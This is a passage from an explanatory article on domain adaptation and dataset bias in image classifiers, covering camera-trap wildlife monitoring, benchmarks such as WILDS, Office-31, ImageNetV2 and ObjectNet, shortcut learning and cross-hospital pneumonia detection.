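# Domain adaptation for image classifiers trained on biased data

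## A classifier trained in one environment and used in another

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that are trained in one setting and used in another. Image classifiers need it because organizations such as hospitals and wildlife agencies collect far more images than their experts can annotate, and the annotated images are seldom a fair sample of what the classifier will face later. Adaptation methods try to compensate for some of this mismatch by using unannotated images from the new setting.

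Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when something warm or moving passes in front of them. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that biologists visit each camera once a month to change the batteries and memory card, and that experts sort the images by hand into species and empty frames. Empty frames occur because wind and rising heat also set the cameras off. Suppose an agency has trained a species classifier on sorted images from a few hundred cameras and now puts up cameras in new places. The new cameras take pictures as fast as the old ones did, but nobody has labelled any of them. The agency needs to know how well the classifier will work in the new places and whether the unlabelled pictures can improve it.

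*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. One of them contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries, with 182 possible labels. About a third of the photographs are labelled "empty".

### Source, target and the unadapted classifier

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution P(x, y) over images x and their correct labels y. The *source domain*, P_S, is the setting from which the labelled training images come. The *target domain*, P_T, is the setting in which the classifier will be used, and the agency has only unlabelled images from it. In the example, the old cameras together make up the source domain and the new cameras make up the target domain. One could also treat each camera as a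 separate domain, as Beery and colleagues do; the choice is partly a matter of convenience.

The classifier has two parts. A neural network turns the photograph into a vector of numbers, φ(x), and a final layer turns that vector into a score for each species. The vector is the photograph's *representation*, and its entries are the *features*. Most adaptation methods work on φ(x) rather than on the pixels.

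The obvious thing to do with the labelled photographs is to choose the classifier h that makes the average loss over them as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)

Here ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the correct label, and the sum runs over the n labelled source images. This is ordinary supervised learning, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The resulting classifier, used unchanged at the new cameras, is called the *source-only model* and is the baseline that an adaptation method has to beat.

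*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new images from the source domain, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on images from a different domain. Koh and colleagues measured both for the camera traps. They trained a source-only model, a standard network called ResNet-50, on 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras. The in-distribution test used 8,154 photographs from the same cameras, taken on other days, and the out-of-distribution test used 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras not used in training. The model scored 47.0 on the first test and 31.0 on the second.

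Those scores are macro F1. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the model identifies with the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so an animal with a handful of photographs counts as much as the thousands of empty frames. Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Common classes dominate plain accuracy, so it would badly mislead an agency that cares about endangered animals.

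A performance gap between two test sets can also arise because the second set is harder. Koh and colleagues guarded against this by randomly assigning cameras to training and test, which with hundreds of cameras should make the two groups about equally difficult. They add that cameras vary a lot, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

### Three kinds of shift

Domains can differ in more than one way, and a method that repairs one kind of difference may do nothing for another, or make it worse. The usual classification starts from two ways of splitting up the joint distribution:

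P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) describes the mix of photographs across all species. P(y) is the frequency of each species. P(y|x) is the probability of each species given the photograph, and P(x|y) describes what photographs of a given species look like.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of images P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the old cameras lit their night pictures with a white flash and the new ones use infrared (the cameras in Beery and colleagues' data include both kinds). The agency now gets many grey, grainy photographs, which were rare before, but an expert would still give any particular photograph the same label at either site.

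Under *label shift*, the class frequencies P(y) change while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a new camera at a water hole may photograph more impala than the earlier cameras did, although each impala looks the same as before. Koh and colleagues point out that every camera trap has its own mix of animals, so some label shift is almost unavoidable.

It is tempting to treat these two as the same thing, since more impala also means a different mix of photographs. But the two conditions usually exclude each other. If P(x|y) stays fixed, Bayes' rule gives

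P_T(y|x) ∝ P_S(y|x) · P_T(y) / P_S(y)

and a change in class frequencies therefore changes the right answer for any photograph that leaves room for doubt. Take a blurred night picture that could equally well show a coyote or a gray fox. Where the two animals are equally common, the probability of a fox is one half. At a new site with nine coyotes to every fox, the identical picture shows a fox with probability 0.1. For a sharp daylight picture the correction hardly matters, because P(y|x) is already near 0 or 1, and then both descriptions can hold at once to a good approximation.

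*Conditional shift* is a change in the relation between an image's features and its label. The clearest case arises when people follow different labeling rules. Koh and colleagues note that some ecologists label every frame in a burst with the animal that set off the camera, even if it has already left the frame, while others label frame by frame. If the first group labeled the old photographs and the second labeled the new ones, the same picture of bare grass would be labeled "ocelot" in the source domain and "empty" in the target domain.

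Conditional shift can also arise when the experts are perfectly consistent, and this case matters more for adaptation. A network keeps only some of the information in a photograph, and may keep the background. Suppose one of the old cameras stood by a stream where ocelots came to drink. Features that respond to the stream bank then predict "ocelot" rather well in the source photographs. At a new site, cattle use the stream. An expert would label every photograph as before, so P(y|x) has not changed, but P(y|φ(x)) has. A feature that predicts the label in the source data but not reliably elsewhere is called a *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, and shortcuts are common in biased image collections. The assumption that the conditional distribution stays the same can therefore hold for whole photographs but fail for the features an adaptation method uses.

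In practice, moving to a new site changes all of these at once. Koh and colleagues list differences between camera traps in illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative numbers of animals. To keep the species the same, Beery and colleagues used 20 cameras from one region, the American Southwest, and trained a classifier on photographs from ten of them. With empty frames removed, the classifier got 19% of photographs wrong at the cameras it had trained on and 41% wrong at new ones. The overall class frequencies in the two groups were similar, so the increase in errors probably comes mainly from differences in how the photographs look, including their backgrounds, rather than from label shift.

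### What an adaptation method receives and what it returns

In *unsupervised domain adaptation* (UDA) a method receives

- n labelled source images (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), a sample from P_S(x, y);
- m target images without labels, a sample from P_T(x);
- the assumption that the same K classes make up the label set in both domains.

The learning algorithm must return a classifier h with a low target error, the probability under P_T that h(x) differs from y. "Unsupervised" means that the target images have no labels, although the source images do. Kouw and Loog distinguish two versions of the goal. The agency may want labels for the photographs it used for adaptation (the backlog on last month's memory cards), or a classifier for photographs the new cameras have not yet taken.

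Computing the target error requires target labels. Strictly interpreted, the setting also rules out using these labels to pick a learning rate or decide when to stop training. Researchers must then choose between adapted models using a *validator*, a score that needs no target labels.

Unlabelled target images show what the target domain looks like. Some methods use them to train the network towards a *domain-invariant representation*, features whose distribution is the same for source and target images. Others have the model label the target images itself and then train on these *pseudo-labels*. Neither approach reveals P_T(y|x) without a further assumption relating the two domains, and the term UDA does not specify that assumption. Zhang (2021), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, lets both P(x) and P(y|x) differ between the domains. Kouw and Loog treat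 an unchanged P(y|x) as one of several conditions under which the target error can be bounded. They conclude that every adaptive classifier fails on some problem, because each depends on such a condition.

The condition on classes, which Zhang calls closed-set adaptation, is plausible when the new cameras are in the same reserve as the old ones, but it fails in another part of the world. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy in a new region sometimes "falls off catastrophically", partly because of new backgrounds and partly because of species that were not in the training data. A classifier with a fixed list of classes will misidentify every animal of those species, however well it adapts to the backgrounds. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) poses this problem, with a new region and a different set of classes.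 *WildIng* (2026) also studies a shift between distant regions, using photographs from the Serengeti savanna, with 46 classes, and from the southwestern United States, with 16.

Several related problems differ from UDA in what the agency has available. In supervised fine-tuning, experts label some of the new photographs and the agency continues training the model on them. Semi-supervised adaptation uses a few labelled target images along with many unlabelled ones. Domain generalisation allows no target images before deployment, so the model must rely on the variety among its training cameras. In source-free adaptation, the agency has the trained model and the unlabelled target images but can no longer use the source images. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled images it receives.

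The WILDS camera-trap task began as domain generalisation. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 819,120 unlabelled photographs from 3,215 other cameras. This brings the task closer to UDA, but none of the added photographs come from the cameras in the test set. An agency that has already collected photographs at its new sites is better placed, because it can adapt its classifier using unlabelled images from those sites.

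### Office objects, clip art and the standard benchmarks

The underlying problem is older than computer vision. Kouw and Loog recount that in the 1970s economists predicted women's wages from data on women who had jobs, but the predictions did not hold for women in general because the two groups differed in age, education and number of children. Language researchers took up domain adaptation before object recognition researchers did.

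Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010), in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, brought the problem to object recognition. They built the collection now known as Office-31, which has pictures of 31 kinds of office object, from staplers to filing cabinets. The pictures came from three sources: product listings on Amazon's website, a good digital SLR camera and a cheap webcam. One standard classifier of the time got 54% of pictures right when its training and test pictures came from the same domain, and 20% when they came from different ones.

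They learned a transformation of the features that brings pictures of the same category closer together across domains. This required labels from the target domain, three pictures per category in the main experiment, so it was not yet UDA. For the hardest change, from Amazon to webcam, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 33% on Amazon pictures and 3% on webcam pictures. The transformation raised the webcam score to 44%, and a more flexible variant raised it to 48%. But using only the few labelled webcam pictures, without adaptation, gave 43%, so most of the improvement could have come from the target labels, which are not available in UDA.

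Office-31 and three later collections became the usual testing ground for UDA.

| Benchmark | What it holds | Change it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 31 categories of office object, three domains | Between web-shop pictures, SLR photographs and webcam photographs |
| Office-Home | 65 categories, four domains | Between art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs |
| VisDA-2017 | 12 categories | From synthetic renderings to real images |
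| DomainNet | Objects in photographs and in stylised pictures | From photographs to sketches, among others |

Papers still report results on these collections. *VT-DUDA* (Qi, Berardini and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three to test a method that generates artificial training pictures in the style of the target domain. The average target accuracy of its source-only models gives some idea of how hard each collection is: 80% on Office-31, 59% on Office-Home and 51% on VisDA-2017. Parts of Office-31 leave little room for improvement. The source-only model already reaches 99% from webcam to SLR photographs, probably partly because Saenko and colleagues photographed the same objects with both cameras.

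Sagawa and colleagues extended the WILDS benchmark because popular benchmarks contained mostly drawings, renderings and handwritten digits, and earlier work had shown that methods that succeed on one type of shift may not succeed on another. A sketch and a photograph of a dog, for example, differ in ways that images from two camera traps or two hospitals do not.

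## How biased image collections produce high test scores

Beery and colleagues' classifier was wrong more than twice as often at new cameras as at the cameras it was trained on. Its score at the training cameras was measured correctly but did not reflect this difference. The people who collect training images usually collect the test images too, from the same places and with the same equipment, so a classifier can do very well on the test by relying on patterns that hold only under those conditions.

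### How bias enters a collection

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) traces the bias in well-known image collections to four sources: selection, capture, labelling, and the choice of pictures that do not show the target object.

Selection bias depends on where the pictures come from. A wildlife agency might put its cameras where rangers can reach them by road, and it will then get few pictures of animals that avoid roads. In collections built from the web, the bias comes from the search terms, because a keyword search returns only certain kinds of picture. Torralba and Efros suggest combining results from search engines in several countries or, better, starting with a large pool of unlabelled images and labelling those.

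Capture bias comes from the way people take pictures. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the frame. Torralba and Efros report that almost all the mugs in a Google image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. A camera trap has a fixed height, angle and flash, so every animal at a site appears against the same few square metres of ground.

Annotators add label bias wherever the categories are vague, since one person may label as "lawn" what another labels as "grass". Ecologists, for example, disagree about how to label the empty frames in a burst.

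A classifier learns partly from pictures without the object, which Torralba and Efros call the negative set. If few of the pictures without boats show water, a boat classifier can treat water as a good sign of a boat. To see how much the negative set matters, they trained a car detector on each of six collections and tested it on cars from its own collection, mixed with non-cars from all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector ranks cars above non-cars. Adding non-cars from the other collections lowered average precision from 67.6 to 53.8 for the detector trained on SUN09, but did not lower it for the one trained on ImageNet, which has a very varied negative set.

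### How a bias becomes a shortcut

A bias can create a shortcut only when it varies with the label. For instance, if the infrared cameras happen to stand where the ocelots are, the classifier can use the greyness of a picture to guess that it shows an ocelot. If all the cameras use an infrared flash, greyness carries no information about the species. The classifier may still do badly on colour pictures later.

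If stream banks and ocelots occur together in the training pictures, ordinary training will use the stream banks to recognise ocelots. The loss depends only on the scores that the network gives to the labels, not on which pixels produced them. Each training step changes the network's weights to lower the loss on a batch of pictures, and strengthening the connection between stream-bank features and the ocelot score lowers that loss. Torralba and Efros point out that almost every picture of a boat contains water, so a "lazy classifier" will learn to detect the boat itself only if the training data also includes many rivers and lakes without boats.

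Leaning on the background can even be the best policy for the source domain. Suppose coyotes and gray foxes are equally common, 95% of the coyote pictures show open scrub and 95% of the fox pictures show woodland. The animal is often small, blurred or half out of the frame, so that its visible features point to the right species only 90% of the time. Suppose also that the two cues go wrong independently of each other. In a picture where the background suggests a coyote and the animal suggests a fox, the odds are

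P(coyote) / P(fox) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 2.1

in favour of the coyote. A classifier that has only these two verdicts to go on, and that makes as few errors as possible on source pictures, will side with the background whenever the verdicts conflict. (A network that also registers how sharp the animal is can do somewhat better, because it can trust a clear view of a fox over the scrub behind it.)

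If the animals were always perfectly visible, the background would still give the wrong answer for 5% of the training pictures, and the loss on those pictures would push the network towards using the animal. But a large network can also eliminate that loss by memorising the exceptions. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) shows how easily this happens. Liu and He drew three sets of pictures at random from one collection and trained a network to name the set each picture belonged to. The sets differed only by chance, so there was no rule to learn. With 10,000 pictures per set, the network still reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures, but it stayed at chance, about 33%, on new ones. Memorising failed at 100,000 pictures per set, and at 10,000 it failed once Liu and He cropped, distorted and blended the pictures during training. Their experiment does not involve backgrounds,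 but the exceptions to a background rule often number far fewer than the 30,000 pictures this network memorised, so a network could plausibly keep the rule and memorise the exceptions.

### What a held-out score estimates

The usual safeguard is to shuffle the labelled pictures, set some aside and test the finished classifier on those. This detects memorisation, as it did in Liu and He's experiment, but not shortcuts, because shuffling leaves the same regularities in both the training and test pictures. If 95% of the foxes in the training pictures stand in woodland, so do about 95% of those in the test pictures.

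For m held-out pictures the score is

(1/m) Σ 1[h(x_j) = y_j]

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This is an estimate of in-distribution accuracy, P_S(h(x) = y), which covers only further draws from the same collection process: the same sites, cameras, search terms and annotators. It is usually a good estimate. With 10,000 test pictures and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. A larger test set makes the estimate of source accuracy still more precise and brings it no closer to accuracy in the target domain.

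Camera traps take pictures in bursts. If individual frames are randomly split between training and test data, pictures of the same animal taken seconds apart end up in both. The test pictures are then not independent of the training pictures, and the score overestimates the classifier's accuracy even for the same cameras on another day.

One possible classifier uses only the background and labels scrub images "coyote" and woodland images "fox". Another uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time at every site.

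| Pictures in which background and label agree | Background classifier | Animal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (source images, held-out test) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% (a new site) | 50% | 90% |
| 10% (a site where foxes live in scrub) | 10% | 90% |

The background classifier's accuracy equals the rate at which background and label agree. It scores five points higher on the held-out test, but it is the worse classifier at any site where agreement is below 90%, and where agreement is 50% it does no better than chance. The held-out test therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, and with thousands of test pictures the difference will look statistically significant.

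The same error affects smaller decisions. Developers use held-out scores to choose an architecture or a learning rate and to decide when to stop training, and each choice can favour the version of the model that relies more on the background.

### Failures that an average hides

The held-out test in the example does contain the evidence against the background classifier. Of 10,000 test pictures, about 500 show an animal against the background typical of the other species. The background classifier gets all 500 wrong, while the animal classifier gets about 50 of them wrong. The trouble, as with rare species, is that average accuracy weights each group of pictures by its size:

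average accuracy = Σ π_g · a_g

Here π_g is the share of pictures in group g and a_g is the accuracy within that group. If accuracy on a group that makes up 1% of the test set falls from 100% to zero, the average falls by one percentage point.

Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest a_g over a list of groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for networks trained in the ordinary way. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is unevenly distributed between men and women, average accuracy was 95.0% but worst-group accuracy was 57.6%, so the network misclassified more than two in five images in one group. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, the figures were 88.6% and 41.7%. On Waterbirds, where researchers deliberately correlated the kind of bird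 with a land or water background, they were 84.1% and 69.1%.

A network may fail on a small group for reasons other than a shortcut. It may have seen too few examples of a rare disease, or the group's images may be harder to classify. Worst-group accuracy also covers only groups that someone has identified and annotated. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that in medicine the relevant groups are often discovered late, and they prove that training a model to protect a list of known groups can raise its error on a group missing from the list.

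### Tests that expose a shortcut

If nobody has annotated the backgrounds, a tester can cut the object out of its picture, place it on a different background and check whether the prediction changes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a benchmark of this kind, with 33 classes, from black swans to dishwashers, each shown in settings that include water, snow, forest, desert and interiors. If accuracy for the same class varies a lot between settings, the classifier depends on the setting. Cutting and pasting can itself cause errors, so a careful tester also moves objects between backgrounds of the same type and subtracts the accuracy lost this way.

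*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tests the recognition of human actions with clips that combine a person from one video with the background of another. One model it tests is CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned pictures, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of written labels. CLIP accepts only still images, so the experiment used the middle frame of each clip, with 400 possible actions as labels. CLIP chose the person's action for 4.32% of the frames and the action that matched the background for 15.07%. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, behaved similarly. For frames set in a weather studio, 89% of the predictions were "presenting weather forecast".

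So pre-training on a very large and varied collection does not remove the dependence on backgrounds. The test is severe, though, because a single frame may not show what a person is doing, which leaves the setting as the only usable information. Most predictions matched neither the person's action nor the action suggested by the background. Animals are usually easier to recognise from a still picture than actions are, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a species classifier.

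One way to detect this bias is to remove the object from the images and see whether the classifier still works. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, report an experiment by Dhar and Shamir (2021), who kept only a 20 × 20 pixel square from the corner of each picture in Yale Faces B, a face recognition collection. The squares contain no face or hair and look blank, but a network trained on them named the right person about 87.8% of the time, against 3.57% for guessing. The likely explanation is that each person was photographed in one session, so lighting or camera noise identifies the session and therefore the person. For Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, blank squares gave 30.75% accuracy, against 12.5% for guessing.

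This shows that a shortcut is available, but a network trained on whole faces might still ignore it. For X-rays, there is some evidence about which parts of an image networks use. Erukude and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Majeed and colleagues, who drew heat maps for networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The highlighted regions were often outside the lungs and sometimes outside the body, and several coincided with text printed on the image.

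For pictures with no blank corner, Erukude and colleagues propose transforming the whole image and retraining the network. A wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse structure and fine detail, should make objects harder to recognise while leaving traces of the camera intact. If accuracy falls, the network was probably using the objects, but they treat steady or rising accuracy as a possible sign of bias. On Imagenette, a set of varied web photographs, accuracy fell from 59% to 50%. On Yale Faces it rose from 70% to 80%, but that collection has only 165 pictures and the test set was 15% of them, so the rise amounts to two or three pictures. On COIL-20, a set of household objects on a turntable, accuracy stayed at 100%, which could also mean that the objects are very easy to recognise. The transform may be useful as a warning, but the blank corners are much stronger evidence. Erukude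 and colleagues say that passing their test does not show that a collection is free of bias.

### When a network can name the collection

All of these tests examine one collection at a time. Torralba and Efros compared collections with a game they called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve collections and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which collection a picture came from. It was right for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing. The collections' different purposes could explain this result, so they repeated the test on cars cropped from pictures in five of the collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pictures that were easiest to classify showed some of the reasons. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

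Liu and He repeated the game with collections meant to be broad. YFCC contains 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million from the web, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a modern network on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of the test pictures, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Across all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on YFCC, CC and DataComp.

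The network picks up cues that people miss, and Liu and He concluded that these go beyond low-level traces such as the way each collection compresses its files. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% when they blurred the pictures, added noise or distorted the colours. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a new classifier on each of several stripped-down versions of the pictures. Accuracy was 82.0% with the original pictures, 73.2% with outlines of objects alone, and 63.8% with one-sentence captions written by another model. Even the average colour of each picture gave 48.5%, partly because pictures in YFCC are darker than those in the other collections.

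Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. They noticed that a network with only 7,000 parameters had reached 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments, far above the human average, which would be odd if the task required understanding content. They attribute such scores to differences in resolution. The three collections contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size.

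They supported this with several experiments. When they gave the trained networks computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking all pictures to 112 × 112 before enlarging them again, which blurs the traces, lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. They also isolated the detail that resizing destroys by shrinking each picture, enlarging it back and taking the difference from the original. Networks trained only on these differences scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

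To measure content without the traces, they used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured versions of a picture. They sorted the pictures into three clusters by their features and matched the clusters to the collections in the way that placed the most pictures correctly. This placed 46.95% of the pictures in the right collection, which they call near chance. The same procedure recovered the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, with 81.8% accuracy.

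Saleknia and Sabokrou make a good case that resolution inflates the 84.7%, but a weaker one that little else remains. The difference images still contain the edges of objects, and Zeng and colleagues found outlines informative, so the 88% does not come from resizing traces alone. Clustering finds the broadest divisions among pictures and can miss smaller but consistent differences. A linear classifier using the same DINOv2 features named the correct collection for 66.9% of pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that such a classifier exploits leftover traces, and they show that it can tell pictures from artificially sharpened copies with the same content 76.6% of the time, while clustering cannot do so at all. But the caption result is hard to explain by resolution, because text has no resolution. The figure for content alone is probably between 47% and the mid-sixties. Saleknia and Sabokrou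 themselves find that the correctly clustered pictures differ in subject: people and interiors in CC, products and logos in DataComp, and outdoor scenes in YFCC.

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to image classification. If a network can tell two collections apart, then P(x) differs between them, but a classifier can't necessarily use that difference as a shortcut. For example, a compression setting shared by every picture of every class in one collection can identify that collection perfectly without helping a classifier tell a fox from a coyote. Ecologists can also label photographs from the same cameras by different rules, which creates a conditional shift that no network could detect from the photographs alone.

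Low-level traces, which Saleknia and Sabokrou treat as superficial, can cause harm in medicine. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could identify almost perfectly which of four public datasets a chest X-ray came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes similar results mostly to brightness and texture, and much less to anatomy. If one hospital supplies most of the sick patients in a pooled collection, its brightness setting predicts disease, and a network can improve its score by using that setting, just as it can by using the stream bank. A network's ability to identify the source doesn't show whether existing disease classifiers do this.

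A more direct check is to train a classifier on one collection and test it on another. Torralba and Efros did this for six collections, using cars and people. For classifiers that identified pictures containing a car, average precision was 53.4 on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. A classifier trained on MSRC fell from 68.4 on MSRC to 9.3 on SUN09.

These drops also have more than one cause. The average results for people fell in the same way, but the classifier trained on ImageNet did better on other collections than on its own (33.9 against 20.7) because some of them contain very easy pictures. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) makes the same point about facial expressions. Part of any gap may reflect difficulty, because a collection full of happy faces is easier than one with many fearful ones. Not every failure involves a shortcut, either. Torralba and Efros remark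 that if the training data define a car as the rear of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. Random assignment, which Koh and colleagues used for their cameras, is impossible for collections that different teams built for different purposes, so a cleaner comparison needs a new test set built by the same method as the old one.

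## How far accuracy falls outside the benchmark

Researchers have compared image classifiers for years on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then saw grids of 48 pictures with the definition of a class and selected the pictures that belonged to it.

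The share of workers who select a picture is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained some pictures from the original test set, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in each of its classes. They then drew ten new pictures per class to match those distributions. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) tested classifiers on a newly collected ImageNet test set, and all of them did worse than on the original. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance variation in a test set of this size is about one percentage point. The paper also reports drops of 3 to 15 points on a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

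One suspect was overuse of the old test sets. Researchers had tuned their models against the same pictures for almost a decade, which could have inflated the scores. But the newest models would then be the most inflated, and their advantage should shrink on new pictures. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. (They concede that overuse could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this check would miss.)

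Accuracy depended heavily on how the pictures were chosen. Recht and colleagues drew three versions of the test from the same pool, all with correctly labelled pictures. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the version with the ten most often selected pictures of each class. It was 3.2 points lower for the version that required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 11.8 points lower for the matched version.

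### The correction to the ImageNet figure

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching was biased. Recht and colleagues estimated most selection frequencies from about ten workers, so each estimate was noisy. The originals had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool contained many doubtful pictures. A Flickr picture with a high score from ten workers was therefore more likely than an original with the same score to be a mediocre picture that scored well by chance.

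Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, with parameters (α + 1, β) for the originals and (α, β) for the pool. Matching on the answers of n workers then produces the mixture

n/(n + α + β) · p_original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_pool

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new test set looks like the unfiltered pool. With forty workers it would be 9%.

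Engstrom and colleagues then asked forty workers about each picture in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the originals. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new pictures, although Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher frequency for the new pictures than for the originals. After correcting for the difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The slope also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the evidence that better models lose less on ImageNetV2 mostly disappears. There is still no sign that better models' advantage shrinks on the new pictures, as it would if the original test set had been overused.

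The correction changes the explanation for the drop more than what the drop means in practice. The best classifier still gets 72% of the new pictures right, and most of its loss comes from pictures that people also find somewhat harder to match to the label. An agency that installs new cameras cannot make their pictures exactly as easy as the old ones, so it should expect to lose accuracy from a harder mix of pictures as well as from any other change.

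### Household objects in random positions

ImageNetV2 shares many of ImageNet's biases, since both consist of photographs that people chose to post. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove some of these biases in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and randomly assigned each object one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. A chair might be photographed on its side in a bathroom, so a classifier should no longer be able to infer the label from the room. After discarding about half of the submissions, they had 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object.

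Barbu and colleagues tested six networks from 2012 to 2018 that had been among the best on ImageNet. The networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the 113 classes that the two datasets share. They attribute the drop to ObjectNet's random conditions, because its pictures are otherwise easy, with objects mostly centred and seldom hidden.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that ObjectNet pictures are not so easy to classify. ImageNet pictures often show a single object, while ObjectNet pictures tend to show several, and a network that names an object other than the labelled one is marked wrong. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and tested the networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy rose 10 to 15 points above the published results, which still leaves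 a drop of very roughly 25 to 35 points from ImageNet. When he tested both versions with his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the full pictures, but his full-picture scores were lower than the published ones. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. He concluded that a gap would remain even on the generous assumption that boxes would add 25 points to the best published result.

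Only part of the improvement comes from correcting a scoring error. Cropping removes the competing objects, but it also removes most of the background and makes the target object larger. It therefore hides failures that ObjectNet was designed to reveal, such as a network failing to recognize a banana because it is on a bathroom floor.

### New cameras, with and without the background

Beery and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their camera-trap photographs. With whole pictures, the error was 19% at familiar cameras and 41% at new ones. Training and testing on crops around the animals reduced these rates to 8.1% and 19.6%. The classifier was still wrong more than twice as often at new cameras, so the background outside the crop is not the only problem. Lighting, camera angle and image quality still affect the crops, which also contain a little vegetation.

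The design rules out some other explanations. For the familiar cameras, the researchers trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days, because splitting at a single date would have mixed in seasonal changes in plants and animals. Using the most confident prediction from each burst of pictures lowered the errors on crops to 7.1% and 15.8%, but the ratio between them stayed much the same.

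People drew the boxes around the animals in this experiment, but an agency would need software to do it. Beery and colleagues later proposed a pipeline that finds animals with a general detector, then trains a species classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still use the 2018 photographs as a test, for instance in *WildIng*.

### The pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

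A medical image classifier may have to work at hospitals that contributed no training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

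A network trained to detect pneumonia on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH. Both also scored lower in Indiana than at the source of their training data, but the Indiana data include only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance. A third network, trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai, had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 in Indiana.

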